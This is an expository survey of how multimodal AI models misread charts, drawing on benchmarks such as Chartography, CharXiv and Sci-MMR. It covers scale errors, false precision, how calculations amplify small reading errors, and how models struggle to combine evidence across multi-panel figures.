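Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash score the same at the 5% margin but are 8 points apart at 1%. Claude Haiku 4.5's score falls by almost half from the loosest margin to the strictest, so it often locates the end of a bar roughly but not exactly. Carstensen shrank every image to at most 1,024 pixels on its longer side, so some of these models might do better on larger images.

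Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026. In Chartography, Garre and colleagues tested the frontier models of July 2026 on harder charts and often found them choosing the right curve but misjudging its position. Because the questions were selected for difficulty, the results show that such errors still happen but not how common they are on ordinary charts.

### How readings go wrong

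One Chartography question is about a growth chart, which paediatricians use to compare a child's height with that of other children the same age. The question asks for the height of a four-year-old girl at the 50th percentile, to the nearest half centimetre. The correct answer is 101.0 cm, and the expert who wrote the question accepted anything from 100 to 101 cm. One frontier model followed the right curve to the right age but answered 101.5 cm.

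This error of about half of one percent would have passed in ChartBench and CRBench. The accepted range is also lopsided, because a model that read the curve half a centimetre too low would have been marked correct. The case is best taken as an example of a model doing everything else correctly and still narrowly missing the accepted range. Other misreadings in Chartography were larger, such as a peak read two gridlines too low or a location assigned to the neighbouring band of a contour map.

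Garre and colleagues suggest four possible causes of misreadings, without measuring how common each one is. Models may mistake the interval between ticks, treat a non-linear scale as linear, snap to a nearby printed label, or report more precision than the chart supports. Each leaves a different kind of error:

| Cause | Example | Correct value | Value read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tick interval | C in 2025, with ticks taken to be 10 apart | 36 | 28 |
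| Logarithmic scale taken as linear | A mark halfway between 10 and 100 | 31.6 | 55 |
| Snapping to a label | C in 2025, rounded to the nearest tick | 36 | 40 |
| False precision | C in 2025, given to two decimals | 36 | 36.47 |

A wrong tick interval can be hard to spot in the final answer. If the model applies the interval to the whole axis from zero, every value is half what it should be, so the growth rates are still correct. If the model counts up from the printed number below the end of the bar, as in the table, the error varies from bar to bar.

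Linear interpolation between two labelled ticks on a logarithmic axis always gives a value that is too high. The relative error is largest about a third of the way up, where a mark at 21 on an axis from 10 to 100 is read as 39. Many logarithmic axes also have unlabelled ticks at 20, 30, 40 and so on, which get closer together towards the next power of ten. A reader who notices this spacing can avoid the mistake.

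Snapping is plausible because models did something similar on the contour plots described above. Kawakatsu and colleagues also found that accuracy on those plots rose as they moved the misleading label further away. But every relevant contour line in that test had its own printed number, and the models chose the wrong one. A bar that ends between two ticks has no number at its end, so the contour results do not show that models round bars to the nearest tick.

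One pixel on the A/B/C chart is 0.2 units, so the second decimal in 36.47 has no basis in the image. This false precision doesn't lower a benchmark score. Chartography's grading rules, for example, accept an overly precise answer if it falls within the allowed range. But a person who copies 36.47 into a spreadsheet may well mistake it for a published figure.

In three-dimensional charts, distance on the screen no longer corresponds to distance in the data. Suppose the designer draws the A/B/C chart in 3D, placing the 2025 bars behind the 2024 bars and shifting them up by 25 pixels. The top of C's 2025 bar is then level with 41 on the front axis, although its value is still 36. To read it correctly, a person measures from the foot of the bar or follows the gridlines on the back wall. If the drawing also uses perspective, the back row shrinks, so a pixel there represents more units than a pixel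 at the front.

Surface plots, which show a quantity as the height of a curved sheet above a floor with two axes, are even harder to read because a point on the sheet has no visible base to measure from. They had some of the lowest scores in Chartography. Garre and colleagues report that no model used the projected gridlines that trained people rely on, and the models' answers scattered around the correct value. This scatter suggests that the models had a rough idea of the shape and guessed the rest. A model that measured screen distance against the nearest axis would more likely be wrong in the same direction each time.

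### Position, length, angle and area

People also read some charts more accurately than others. In 1984 the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill ranked the judgments that charts require by how accurately people make them. Their ranking, given earlier, runs from position along a common scale (most accurate) through length, angle and area to colour (least accurate). It is the basis for the common advice to prefer bar charts to pie charts.

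Their experiments tested part of it on 51 people. In one, participants saw a bar or pie chart of five numbers and estimated each of the smaller ones as a percentage of the largest. Each answer was scored by adding one-eighth to its error in percentage points and taking the base-2 logarithm, so a lower score is better. *Evaluating 'Graphical Perception' with Multimodal LLMs* (Nguyen, Maeda and colleagues, 2025) gives the human averages as 1.035 for bars and 2.05 for pies, which correspond to typical errors of about 1.9 and 4.0 points. In a second experiment, on grouped and stacked bars, the average errors ranged from about 2.5 to 6.5 points, and the tasks that Cleveland and McGill ranked hardest were those that required judging length.

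Nguyen and colleagues gave similar charts to GPT-4o, two Gemini models and Llama 3.2-Vision, all from 2024 or earlier. They report that the models beat people on both bars and pies, with scores between −1.86 and −2.42. This comparison looks unreliable because the models seem to have answered on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human errors are in percentage points. On a scale from 0 to 1, even the largest possible error would score 0.17, which is better than the human average for bars.

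Comparing each model's own scores on bars and pies avoids this problem. GPT-4o and both Gemini models did better on bars, as people do, while Llama 3.2-Vision did slightly better on pies. However, the images were only 100 × 100 pixels, and the difference was small for most of the models.

In EncQA, Mukherjee and colleagues covered more of the ranking. They asked models for single values from charts that used position, length, area or the lightness of a colour, and accepted answers within 5%. The table gives the percentage correct:

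| Encoding | GPT-4o | OpenAI o1 | Phi-3.5 | InternVL2-26B | Molmo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 54 | 48 | 72 | 48 | 60 |
| Length | 38 | 34 | 64 | 72 | 64 |
| Area | 20 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Lightness | 16 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

All five models did far better with position and length than with area and lightness, and three of the five did best with position, which is close to the human order. But the charts that used area and lightness also needed a legend, while the others needed only an axis, so the extra step may have caused the worse results, not the encoding itself. The test did not include angle.

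The scores for GPT-4o and o1 are also less impressive than they look. The values in these charts came from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, so a model that always answered 50 would be within 5% of the truth about 38% of the time, the same as GPT-4o's score for length.

Results on whole chart types don't show a common order of difficulty either. He et al. tested models on 3,600 charts without printed values and expressed each error as a percentage of the largest value in the chart. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error of 3.8% on bar charts and 11.6% on pies, which agrees with the human ranking. GPT-4.1 did worse on bars (10.5%) than on pies (4.6%). Radar charts were worst for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 28.0%, but GPT-4.1 read them slightly better than bars.

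Radar charts were still especially hard across all 26 models in *ChartArena* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which asked the models to recover the data from charts, including printed photos and hand drawings. But GPT-5's English results were even lower for box plots and for charts that combine several types. He and colleagues suspect that the differences between chart types come from the models' training data, in which bars and lines are common and radar charts are rare. If so, Cleveland and McGill's ranking is a poor guide to which chart a particular model will read best, and the only way to find out is to test it.

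## Calculating with the values that were read

After reading 50, 64, 42, 56, 30 and 36 off the A/B/C chart, a model still has to calculate three growth rates and pick the largest. The arithmetic is simple, but the model may calculate the wrong quantity, or calculate the right one from slightly inaccurate readings.

### What questions ask a model to calculate

Most chart questions use a small set of operations. The question templates that Kondic and colleagues wrote for ChartNet cover sums, differences, averages, medians, ratios and comparisons between two values. The arithmetic questions in *ChartWalker* (2026), a benchmark that combines several charts or a chart and a text, require a difference, sum, ratio or growth rate. *TSVer* (2025), a benchmark for checking claims against time series, adds operations over a span of years, such as finding the number of years with growth, the largest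 drop in a single year or a country's average rank.

Harder questions require several operations in sequence. One example question in *VisDoT* (2026) asks by what percentage the average of one category exceeds the median of another. Another asks how many regions are above the overall average, so the model has to read every region's value before it can compare any of them with the average.

### Settling the quantity first

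Before calculating, a model has to identify the units. If the axis title of the A/B/C chart were "Sales (thousands)", B's rise would be 14,000, not 14. Its growth rate would still be 33.3%, because dividing one value by the other cancels the multiplier. Missing a multiplier therefore makes sums and differences wrong but doesn't affect ratios or growth rates, unless the two values come from axes with different multipliers.

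Changes in percentages are another source of confusion. B's share of all sales rose from 34.43% in 2024 to 35.90% in 2025, an increase of 1.47 percentage points, or 4.3% relative to the starting share. Benchmark questions can leave it unclear which kind of figure is wanted. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example question about the "percentage difference" between the best and worst models on a mathematics test, where scores are normally percentages already. If the scores were 90% and 60%, the answer could be 30 points, 50% (relative to the lower score) or 33% (relative to the higher score).

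The last two answers differ only in the denominator. B's rise of 14 is 33.3% of its 2024 value, 25% of its 2025 value and 41.2% of the combined rise of all three products. The failure analysis in *ChartAgent* (2025) lists undefined denominators among the ambiguities that led to wrong answers.

Models also pick the wrong operation even when the question is clear. In *AI can't read an investor deck*, Chauhan, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 25 financial tasks, presenting each task once as an image of the page and once with its information typed out. Even with the numbers typed out, the models sometimes gave an absolute difference instead of a percentage change, or inverted a ratio. On the A/B/C chart, those mistakes would give 14 instead of 33.3% for B's growth, and 0.75 instead of 1.33 for the ratio of B's 2025 value to its 2024 value.

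Questions about professional charts may also require a formula that they don't state. One Chartography task asks for the minimum width of a riprap apron, a bed of loose stone that protects the ground below an outlet pipe. The correct answer is 30 feet, which is the pipe's 4-foot diameter plus a length of 26 feet read from the chart. Garre and colleagues describe a typical failure in which the model read the length as about 32 feet, invented a formula that adds three times the diameter, and answered 44 feet. Either mistake alone would have made the answer wrong, since the misread length gives 36 feet with the correct formula and the invented formula gives 38 feet with the correct length.

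### How arithmetic enlarges reading errors

Suppose a model reads B's bars as 44 and 54 instead of 42 and 56. Both readings are within the usual 5% margin. The effect on the answer depends on the operation:

| Quantity | Correct | From the misread values | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of B's two years | 98 | 98 | 0% |
| B's share of all sales in 2025 | 35.9% | 35.1% | −2.3% |
| Ratio of B's 2025 value to its 2024 value | 1.33 | 1.23 | −8.0% |
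| B's rise in units | 14 | 10 | −28.6% |
| B's growth | 33.3% | 22.7% | −31.8% |

A grew by 28%, so the model now names A as the fastest-growing product. It would still rank the products' 2025 sales correctly, because A's bar is 14% taller than B's.

The sum is exactly right only because one reading is 2 units too high and the other 2 units too low. Even when errors don't cancel, a sum or mean of positive values that are each read to within 5% is itself within 5%. Subtraction is riskier because the errors can add up while the result is much smaller than the values read. An error of 2 units is minor for a bar of 42 or 56, but here the two errors together shift the difference, which is only 14, by 4 units.

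For growth from a value a to a value b, a simple approximation gives the size of the effect:

error in growth ≈ (b/a) × (relative error of b − relative error of a)

For B, b/a is 1.333, and the relative errors are −3.6% for b and +4.8% for a. The formula gives an error of about −11 percentage points, close to the actual −10.6.

If both readings are off by the same percentage, the bracket is zero and the growth rate is still right. If the errors have opposite signs, their effects add together. Two readings at the 5% limit can shift B's growth by about 13 points. For a product whose sales barely changed, the same errors can shift growth by about 10 points, enough to turn a small rise into a fall.

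The formula also shows that B's calculated growth is within 5% of the correct 33.3% only if the relative errors of the two readings differ by no more than 1.25 percentage points. Naming the right product can require similar accuracy. If the model misreads all four of A's and B's bars by slightly more than 1%, in the least favourable directions, A's calculated growth exceeds B's. On this chart, that is an error of 2 to 4 pixels per bar. The PlotQA scores given above fell for every model listed when the margin tightened from 5% to 1%, so many readings counted as correct at the 5% margin are too inaccurate for this kind of calculation.

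Larger misreadings were still common in models from late 2025. *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026) reports how many points models lose to each type of error when they convert charts into tables. GPT-5.1 lost 22.8 points out of 100 to wrong values, while no model lost more than 1.4 to wrong labels. Any calculation from such a table would use the wrong values.

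### One misread value and early rounding

Garre and colleagues found that misreadings like those described above often led to a wrong answer even though the model used the right formula and procedure. Surge AI, the company behind Chartography, points out that such an answer can look persuasive because most of the reasoning is correct. Chartography's questions often require several readings that depend on one another, so an early mistake can also make the model look in the wrong place for the next value.

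The same problem appeared in one of the financial tasks, where the models had to find the gap in dollars between two trend lines on a price chart. All three models correctly answered $4.00 when the information was typed out, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro got it right from the image. GPT-5.4 answered $4.30, just outside the tolerance, and Claude Opus 4.6 read the wrong point on the chart and answered $2.00. Chauhan and colleagues conclude that the models could calculate the gap but could not reliably read the prices.

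Rounding too early can make the answer wrong even when every reading is right. Garre and colleagues report that several models rounded each intermediate reading, even when the question asked for precision. On the A/B/C chart, rounding the six values to the nearest 5 gives growth of 30% for A, 37.5% for B and 16.7% for C, so B is still correctly identified as the fastest-growing product, but its growth figure is wrong. Rounding the ratios instead is worse here, because A's 1.28 and B's 1.333 both become 1.3 and the two products appear to tie at 30%.

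The remedy for rounding error is to keep the extra digits until the end of the calculation, even if the chart is too coarse to justify them in the final answer. A model that runs code can do this easily and avoid arithmetic errors, but the code won't correct a value that the model misread.

### Whether arithmetic itself is a weakness

In August 2026, Oamen and colleagues reported how eight models answered four types of question about 250 bar charts, line plots and pie charts from scientific papers. The table gives the percentage correct for the two strongest models:

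| Question type | What it asks for | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | The number of bars, lines or other elements | 89.2 | 76.1 |
| Computation | Differences, ratios or sums of values on the chart | 79.4 | 82.8 |
| Comparison | Which element is larger, or the order of several | 89.6 | 77.9 |
| Pattern analysis | Trends, turning points or anomalies | 70.0 | 72.0 |

Arithmetic does not seem to be the main weakness. GPT-5.2 and three of the open models scored highest on computation, and both leading models scored lowest on pattern analysis, which usually needs less calculation. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 10 points lower on computation than on comparison, but arithmetic may not be the reason, since computation needs the values themselves and comparison often needs only their order.

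The smaller gaps in the table mean little. All eight models' scores on pattern analysis are even whole numbers, which would be very unlikely with 250 questions but is expected with 25 or 50, where each answer is worth four or two percentage points. GPT-4o drafted the questions and reference answers, although people reviewed them. The models also had to answer all four questions about a figure at once, in one to three sentences each, which left little room to write out a calculation.

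Studies that sort wrong answers by hand also find few arithmetic errors in strong models. In *DataVista*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 120 wrong answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions about charts in videos. Only one (0.8%) was a purely arithmetic error. Another 36.7% came from misreading values or text, and 37.5% from misjudging whether the evidence supported a claim. The multiple-choice format may hide some arithmetic errors, because a model may recheck its work when its result isn't among the options.

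*HakushoBench* (Sugiura, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) contains questions about charts and tables from Japanese government reports, none of them multiple choice. About three in ten require several steps, such as reading several values and calculating a ratio. Gemini 3 Pro answered 93.9% correctly. In a sample of 50 answers marked wrong, the paper attributes 22 to errors of perception and only 3 to errors of reasoning. Another 22 were not clear errors by the model, because the reference answer was ambiguous or the model judge had made a mistake.

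Chubarova, Kuleshova and colleagues (2026), in *BEAR-Bench*, found a similar pattern on pages from business and scientific documents in English and Russian, many of which contain charts or diagrams. They labelled 62 wrong answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro with five types of error, sometimes giving one answer several labels:

| Error type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Locating and matching | Choosing a neighbouring element, or attaching a label to the wrong object |
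| Counting and aggregating | Missing a point, counting one too many, or adding up elements incorrectly |
| Reading text and visual attributes | Misreading a number, a small label, a colour or a marker shape |
| Extracting chart values | Misreading a scale, a peak or the coordinates of a point |
| Meaning, logic and arithmetic | Using the wrong unit or formula, ignoring a condition, or miscalculating |

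Most of the errors were in locating and matching or in reading text and visual attributes. But 62 answers is a small sample, and the researchers chose it to cover varied documents and levels of complexity, so the shares are rough. The last category also mixes arithmetic with misunderstood questions, and some incorrect sums fall under counting, so the labels cannot show how many errors were arithmetic.

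Chubarova and colleagues' results by question length are more informative. For the frontier models they plotted, accuracy did not fall steadily as the number of steps, estimated by annotators, rose from two to more than ten. A model with a 2% chance of a slip at every step would show a steady fall, and would fail about 18% of ten-step questions from slips alone. The step estimates are rough, but the result suggests that long chains of reasoning were not the main obstacle.

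The financial tasks gave the opposite result. The three models still failed 5 to 7 of the 25 tasks when the information was typed out, and only 4 or 5 more when they had to read the page. Chauhan and colleagues emphasise the loss from reading, but in their totals reading added no more failures than the models already had without it. However, the failures they give as examples came from choosing the wrong operation, not from errors in multiplication or division.

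Longer calculations may still cause arithmetic errors. *Large Language Models Achieve Gold Medal Performance at the International Olympiad* (2025) reports results on astronomy exams for models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models lost few points to calculation errors in the theory exams but a significant share in the data-analysis exams, where Gemini 2.5 Pro lost as many points to calculation errors as to misread plots and images.

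Image input may make calculation errors more likely. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) compares the same text problems typed out and shown as images. Calculation errors made up 16.7% of the errors on images, a larger share than on typed text, and the study attributes this to models writing out fewer intermediate steps. The problems were not about charts, but a model that answers a chart question without writing out its working would lose the same chance to catch a mistake.

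Small models are weaker at reasoning too. In *MERIT* (2026), the open model Qwen3-VL-8B made 405 errors on images of tables, including 199 in reasoning and 167 in perception. Tables print their values, so a model has less to estimate than on a chart, and the balance between the two kinds of error could be different on charts. An experiment discussed below separates reading from calculation more directly by giving a model the correct coordinates of the marks.

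### How much has changed since 2024

In 2024, reading errors were often so large that even correct arithmetic would have given a wrong answer. *Chat BCG* (2024) reports that GPT-4o's readings of charts without printed values were off by 55% on average and Gemini 1.5 Flash's by 53%, compared with an estimated 10% to 20% for people. If a model read B's 2024 bar 55% too high and its 2025 bar 55% too low, it would calculate a fall of 61% instead of growth of 33%. Low scores from that period on calculation questions are therefore weak evidence of poor arithmetic.

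Newer models fixed many of these failures without special instructions. *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V’s Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting* (2025) covers 107 chart questions that GPT-4V had answered incorrectly. GPT-5 was much more accurate on them, and changing the wording of the prompt had only small effects.

Training models to reason at length also seems to have helped with long calculations. On BEAR-Bench, the open Qwen3-VL models trained only to follow instructions were less accurate on questions with seven or more steps than on shorter ones, while the newer Qwen3.5 models, which were trained to reason, were about equally accurate on both.

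Chartography's findings on misread inputs and early rounding describe models from July 2026, when the best score was 45.0%. By late November, Garre and colleagues' leaderboard showed 71.6% for Gemini 4 Argon, 71.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. The best models now fail far fewer of these tasks, but it is unclear from the scores whether they read the values better, calculate more carefully, or both.

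## Combining evidence across a chart and its panels

The six bars of the A/B/C chart share one plot, one axis and one legend. Figures in reports and scientific papers often spread their data over several panels, and answering a single question may require the legend of one panel, the axis of another and a sentence from the caption.

### What combining adds

Suppose the A/B/C chart shows sales in the north, and a second panel of the same size shows sales in the south. The southern axis runs from 0 to 160 with a tick every 40, and only the northern panel has a legend. The question is which product's sales grew fastest in the two regions combined.

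| Product | North, 2024 and 2025 | South, 2024 and 2025 | Combined growth | Combined growth if the northern axis is used for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 and 64 | 100 and 104 | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| B | 42 and 56 | 80 and 84 | 14.8% | 19.5% |
| C | 30 and 36 | 60 and 70 | 17.8% | 18.3% |

The answer is C, although B grew fastest in the north. To work this out, a model has to match each of the twelve values to its product, region and year, add the values in the right pairs, and then compare growth rates.

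The model also has to work out that the two panels share a legend but not an axis. If it reads the southern bars against the northern axis, it halves all six values and answers B. Halving every value in a single panel would leave the growth rates unchanged, but here it changes the answer because the south then counts for too little in the combined sales. A model that uses the right axis but reverses the two years in the south also answers B, because C's combined sales then seem to fall from 100 to 96.

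Some questions also require the model to link captions or annotations to the plot. Suppose an asterisk marks a provisional figure, as explained in the caption, and the question is about final figures only. The model has to find that explanation, find the asterisks in the plot and leave out the bars beneath them, and reading the bars more precisely would not help with these steps.

Other questions depend on a pattern across many points, such as whether two quantities rise together on a scatter plot. Missing one point out of 200 rarely matters, and independent reading errors largely average out. If each reading is typically off by 5 units, the mean of 100 readings is off by about half a unit. A shared error, such as overlooking all the pale points, does not average out. Experiments discussed below directly test how well models judge such patterns.

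### How errors accumulate

When an answer depends on every reading, even a low error rate causes many failures. If a model gets each of n readings right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets all n right with probability pⁿ:

| Accuracy per reading | 2 readings | 6 readings | 12 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.0% | 94.1% | 88.6% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 73.5% | 54.0% |
| 90% | 81.0% | 53.1% | 28.2% |

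A model would need 98.3% accuracy on each bar to get all six bars of the original chart right nine times out of ten.

Real errors are not independent, however. A model that mistakes the tick interval can misread every bar in the panel, and one that confuses two legend entries mislabels both series. A small or blurred image makes every reading harder. Errors also pass from one step to the next. Garre and colleagues read failed attempts at Chartography and found that longer reasoning often preserved a wrong observation. The models worked out further consequences of the misread value instead of rechecking the chart.

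This dependence matters because a model that averages 95% accuracy per reading can have anywhere from a 70% to a 95% chance of getting all six right. The chance is 70% if no chart contains more than one error, and 95% if every chart with an error has all six readings wrong. If errors are independent, it is 73.5%, near the bottom of the range. A model that reads with 99% accuracy on four charts out of five and 79% on the fifth also averages 95%, but it gets all six readings right about 80% of the time.

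Multiplying probabilities therefore overstates how often long questions fail if errors cluster on difficult charts. Clustering may be one reason frontier models' accuracy on BEAR-Bench did not fall steadily as the number of steps rose. The formula also overstates failures on questions that tolerate some error. On the original chart, a model can read C's 2025 bar as 39 instead of 36 and still correctly name B as the fastest-growing product.

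### CharXiv and the gap between describing and reasoning

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) built CharXiv to test how well models read basic elements separately from how well they handle more complex reasoning. It contains 2,323 charts from preprints in eight academic subjects, dating from January 2020 to September 2023. Graduate students selected each chart from ten candidate figures, picking one that looked different from those already chosen. Many of the charts have several panels or combine several chart types.

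Each chart comes with four descriptive questions made from 19 templates. The templates cover features such as the title, the highest labelled tick, the names in the legend and the number of lines. If the figure has several panels, the question specifies which panel it is about. One of the four questions is deliberately unanswerable, for example because it is about the title of a panel that has none, and the model has to recognise this.

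Each chart also has one reasoning question. A graduate student looked at the chart and ten sample questions and answers from GPT-4V, then chose one of the questions, adapted one or wrote a new one. The question had to have a definite answer that a reader could find without the caption or advanced specialist knowledge. GPT-4o judged whether each response matched the reference answer.

The table gives the percentage correct on the 1,000 charts of the validation set. The last column gives GPT-4o's score when it had to guess without seeing the chart.

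| Questions | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o without the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| All descriptive questions | 92.1 | 84.5 | 19.9 |
| Descriptive: total number of labelled ticks | 92.9 | 59.8 | 5.4 |
| All reasoning questions | 80.5 | 47.1 | 10.8 |
| Reasoning: answer is text on the chart | 77.3 | 50.0 | 4.3 |
| Reasoning: answer is other text | 77.8 | 61.6 | 39.4 |
| Reasoning: answer is a number on the chart | 84.9 | 47.8 | 5.6 |
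| Reasoning: answer is another number | 83.4 | 34.5 | 16.2 |

These results are now out of date, since Garre and colleagues put frontier models at around 90% on CharXiv in July 2026. But the gap between GPT-4o's two overall scores, 84.5% and 47.1%, shows that in 2024 a leading model could often identify the parts of a chart without being able to answer a harder question about it. People's scores also dropped on the harder questions, but by 12 points instead of 37.

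The gap does not show that combining evidence was the weak step. None of the 19 descriptive templates requires a model to give the value of a bar or point, so a model could get a perfect descriptive score without estimating a value from an axis. Some reasoning questions require such estimates, so errors in reading values contribute to the gap.

Accumulated errors probably contribute too. People scored 92.1% on descriptive questions and 80.5% on reasoning questions. If each step of a reasoning question were as hard as a descriptive question, and the errors were independent, that drop would correspond to two or three steps. The same number of steps would lower GPT-4o's score from 84.5% to about 64%, but it scored about 47%, which would take four or five steps. The 17-point gap suggests that something in the reasoning questions was especially hard for the model. This rough calculation doesn't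 show whether that was value reading, combining evidence or something else.

The template about labelled ticks is better evidence of a problem with combining. It asks for the total number of labelled ticks across all axes, which requires counting but no value reading or other calculation. GPT-4o identified the first or last labelled tick on an axis 83% to 88% of the time, but got the total right only 59.8% of the time. Of the 24 models in the study, 20 scored below 10% on the total, close to guessing. However, missing a single tick makes the total wrong, so some of these errors may come from failing to see a tick.

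Models scored lower on descriptive questions when figures had more panels. With six or more panels, the scores of selected commercial models were 10% to 30% lower, and those of open models were 30% to 50% lower. But Wang and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of panels and the reasoning scores. Many reasoning questions may concern only one panel, which could explain this. If so, the number of panels in a figure is a poor guide to how much information a question requires a model to combine.

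### Rebuilding a whole figure

One way to make a model attend to every panel is to have it redraw the figure. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested 14 models this way in *RealChart2Code* (March 2026). They designed 1,016 charts from data sets on the data-sharing site Kaggle. Every chart had either several panels or a combination of chart types. Five Python developers wrote the reference code.

In the basic task, the model sees only the image and has to write code that reproduces it. A second task adds the raw data files. In a third, with 864 items, the model has to correct a flawed chart in a conversation with a user.

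Code that does not run scores zero. If it runs, a panel of model judges awards 0, 1 or 2 points on each of eight criteria, so a perfect copy earns 16. The criteria are chart type, layout, text, axes, colours, style, completeness and the pattern of the data. In the basic task, a copy earns both points for the data pattern if it places the data with more than 95% accuracy, and neither point if the error is above 15%.

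The table compares the basic task with *ChartMimic*, an older benchmark of simpler charts. The last column divides each average score by the share of code that ran.

| Model | ChartMimic, out of 100 | Code that ran on RealChart2Code | Average score, out of 16 | Average when the code ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 82.1% | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.3 | 87.7% | 7.8 | 8.9 |
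| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.1 | 85.8% | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.8 | 71.2% | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.4 | 49.2% | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 76.9 | 54.3% | 3.5 | 6.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro averaged 8.1 points across all three tasks, about half the maximum, though it had scored above 90% on the older benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues attribute such drops to complex layouts and real data. But the two benchmarks use different scoring rules, so a fall from 96% to about 50% does not mean that the model was half as good at interpreting charts.

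Part of the drop also comes from programming errors. In roughly 20% of cases, Qwen3-VL-235B used functions or settings that do not exist, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models lose about half their performance*. GPT-5.1 scored well below Claude Opus 4.5 overall, but most of that difference disappears when only working code is scored. Even then, the best model in the table lost almost a third of the points, and GPT-5.1 lost half.

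The commercial models made few syntax errors. When they failed, they typically got the structure right but attached a series to the wrong axis or gave it the wrong visual attributes. Reading the southern bars against the northern axis is a similar mistake. In the conversations, models often made the correction the user asked for but broke a part of the figure that had been right.

All five commercial models scored lower when they also received the raw data. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 9.0 to 6.7 points and Claude Opus 4.5 from 7.8 to 7.4. But the raw data also made the task harder, because the models had to select and process the right columns from large files. The scoring also differed, comparing the model's data processing with the reference code instead of comparing the pictures. The lower scores are therefore only weak evidence that reading values from the image was not the main obstacle.

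Rebuilding a figure tests more of it than answering a question does, because the model has to reproduce every part. If a question is only about growth in the north, the answer won't show whether the model ignored the southern panel, but a redrawn figure will. Guessing is also much less likely to succeed. But a model can copy both panels accurately without relating them, and it doesn't need to know that C grew fastest overall. Rebuilding is therefore a better test of whether a model has captured everything in the figure than of whether it can draw a conclusion from it.

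### Finding all the evidence

*Sci-MMR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can draw such conclusions, using 235 tasks from 170 papers in biology, chemistry, computer science and physics. Each task requires a scientific conclusion based on several observations. The average task involves nine figure panels, though half the tasks involve five or fewer. Some panels are not charts, so the results apply to scientific figures in general.

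For each task, experts marked the relevant regions of the figures and wrote down what a reader can observe there. The researchers could then give a model these observations and see whether it reached the right conclusion. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, under four conditions:

| What the model receives with the question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Captions without figures | 38.7% |
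| Figures | 46.1% |
| Figures and a tool for cropping and magnifying them | 50.6% |
| Figures and the written observations | 73.5% |

Giving the models the written observations raised their accuracy by 27 percentage points overall, and from 10.6% to 54.8% on the 81 hardest tasks. The observations tell the models both where to look and what they should see, so the gain shows how much accuracy the models lose in finding and reading the evidence combined. Even with the observations, the models got more than a quarter of the tasks wrong. In those cases, they mostly had trouble relating the observations to one another or to scientific knowledge.

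A correct answer doesn't prove that a model read the figures. With captions but no figures, the models answered nearly 39% of the questions correctly, and adding the figures raised this by only 7 points on average. Intern-S2, the weakest model with figures, did 10 points better with captions alone. Even when models saw the figures, responses that stated less than a fifth of the required observations were still right 25% of the time. The models may have used evidence they didn't state, but some of these correct answers probably came from background knowledge or guessing.

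Li and colleagues sorted the 1,014 wrong answers that the models gave from the figures alone:

| Type of failure | Wrong answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not reaching or locating the evidence | 407 | 40.1% |
| Misinterpreting the evidence | 279 | 27.5% |
| Not making full use of the written observations | 142 | 14.0% |
| Drawing the wrong final conclusion | 43 | 4.2% |
| Extracting too little from the right regions | 31 | 3.1% |
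| Other | 112 | 11.0% |

Failure to reach or locate evidence was the largest category of error for every model, ranging from 37% of errors for Claude Opus 4.8 to 48% for Kimi K2.7. The models' use of the cropping tool is consistent with this. In runs where they cropped an image, they reached at least one of the marked regions 62.1% of the time but all of them only 12.7% of the time. This measure is strict, though, because a crop counted only if it overlapped closely with a marked region, so a large crop that contained the whole region could still count as a miss.

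The categories are less clear-cut than they appear in the table, because the researchers inferred the causes by comparing each model's results across conditions and did not observe them directly. If a model fails with the figures alone, succeeds with the written observations, and fails again with the cropping tool without reaching every marked region, this counts as a failure to reach or locate the evidence. But the model may have seen the right region in the full image and misread it, in which case the written observation would also have corrected the mistake. A failure counts as extracting too little only if the model reached every marked region, which rarely happened, so that category's 3.1% share almost certainly understates how often models misread what they found.

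Li and colleagues also count the 142 cases of underused observations as failures to acquire evidence, which brings that group to 57.2% of errors, against 31.8% for reasoning. But in those cases the model had already written the evidence down. Counting them as reasoning failures instead puts reasoning at 45.8% of errors and acquiring evidence at 43.2%. The data support the claim that models often miss evidence spread over many panels, but they do not establish that this is a bigger problem than failing to use the evidence.

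### Conventions that the chart leaves unstated

Readers sometimes have to combine a chart with knowledge from outside the figure. CharXiv's questions avoid requiring advanced specialist knowledge, but Chartography's may assume whatever a professional in the field would know, including rules about how to use a particular kind of chart.

The riprap task described above depends on such a rule. It involves a 48-inch outlet pipe carrying 73 cubic feet per second. The design chart has a separate curve for each pipe diameter, and 73 is below the range the 48-inch curve covers. Standard practice is then to use the curve's lowest plotted value, 26 feet, which leads to the correct width of 30 feet.

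Garre and colleagues report that many models extrapolated beyond the end of the curve instead, and that none followed the professional rule. The rule is cautious because a smaller flow should need a shorter apron, so the lowest plotted value is more likely to be too long than too short. Extrapolating can seem just as reasonable to someone who does not know the rule, but a model that continued the curve down to 24 feet would calculate a width of 28 feet, just outside the accepted range of 29 to 31.

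The model that answered 44 feet must have made another mistake, because extending the curve to a smaller flow should give a length below 26 feet, not about 32 feet.

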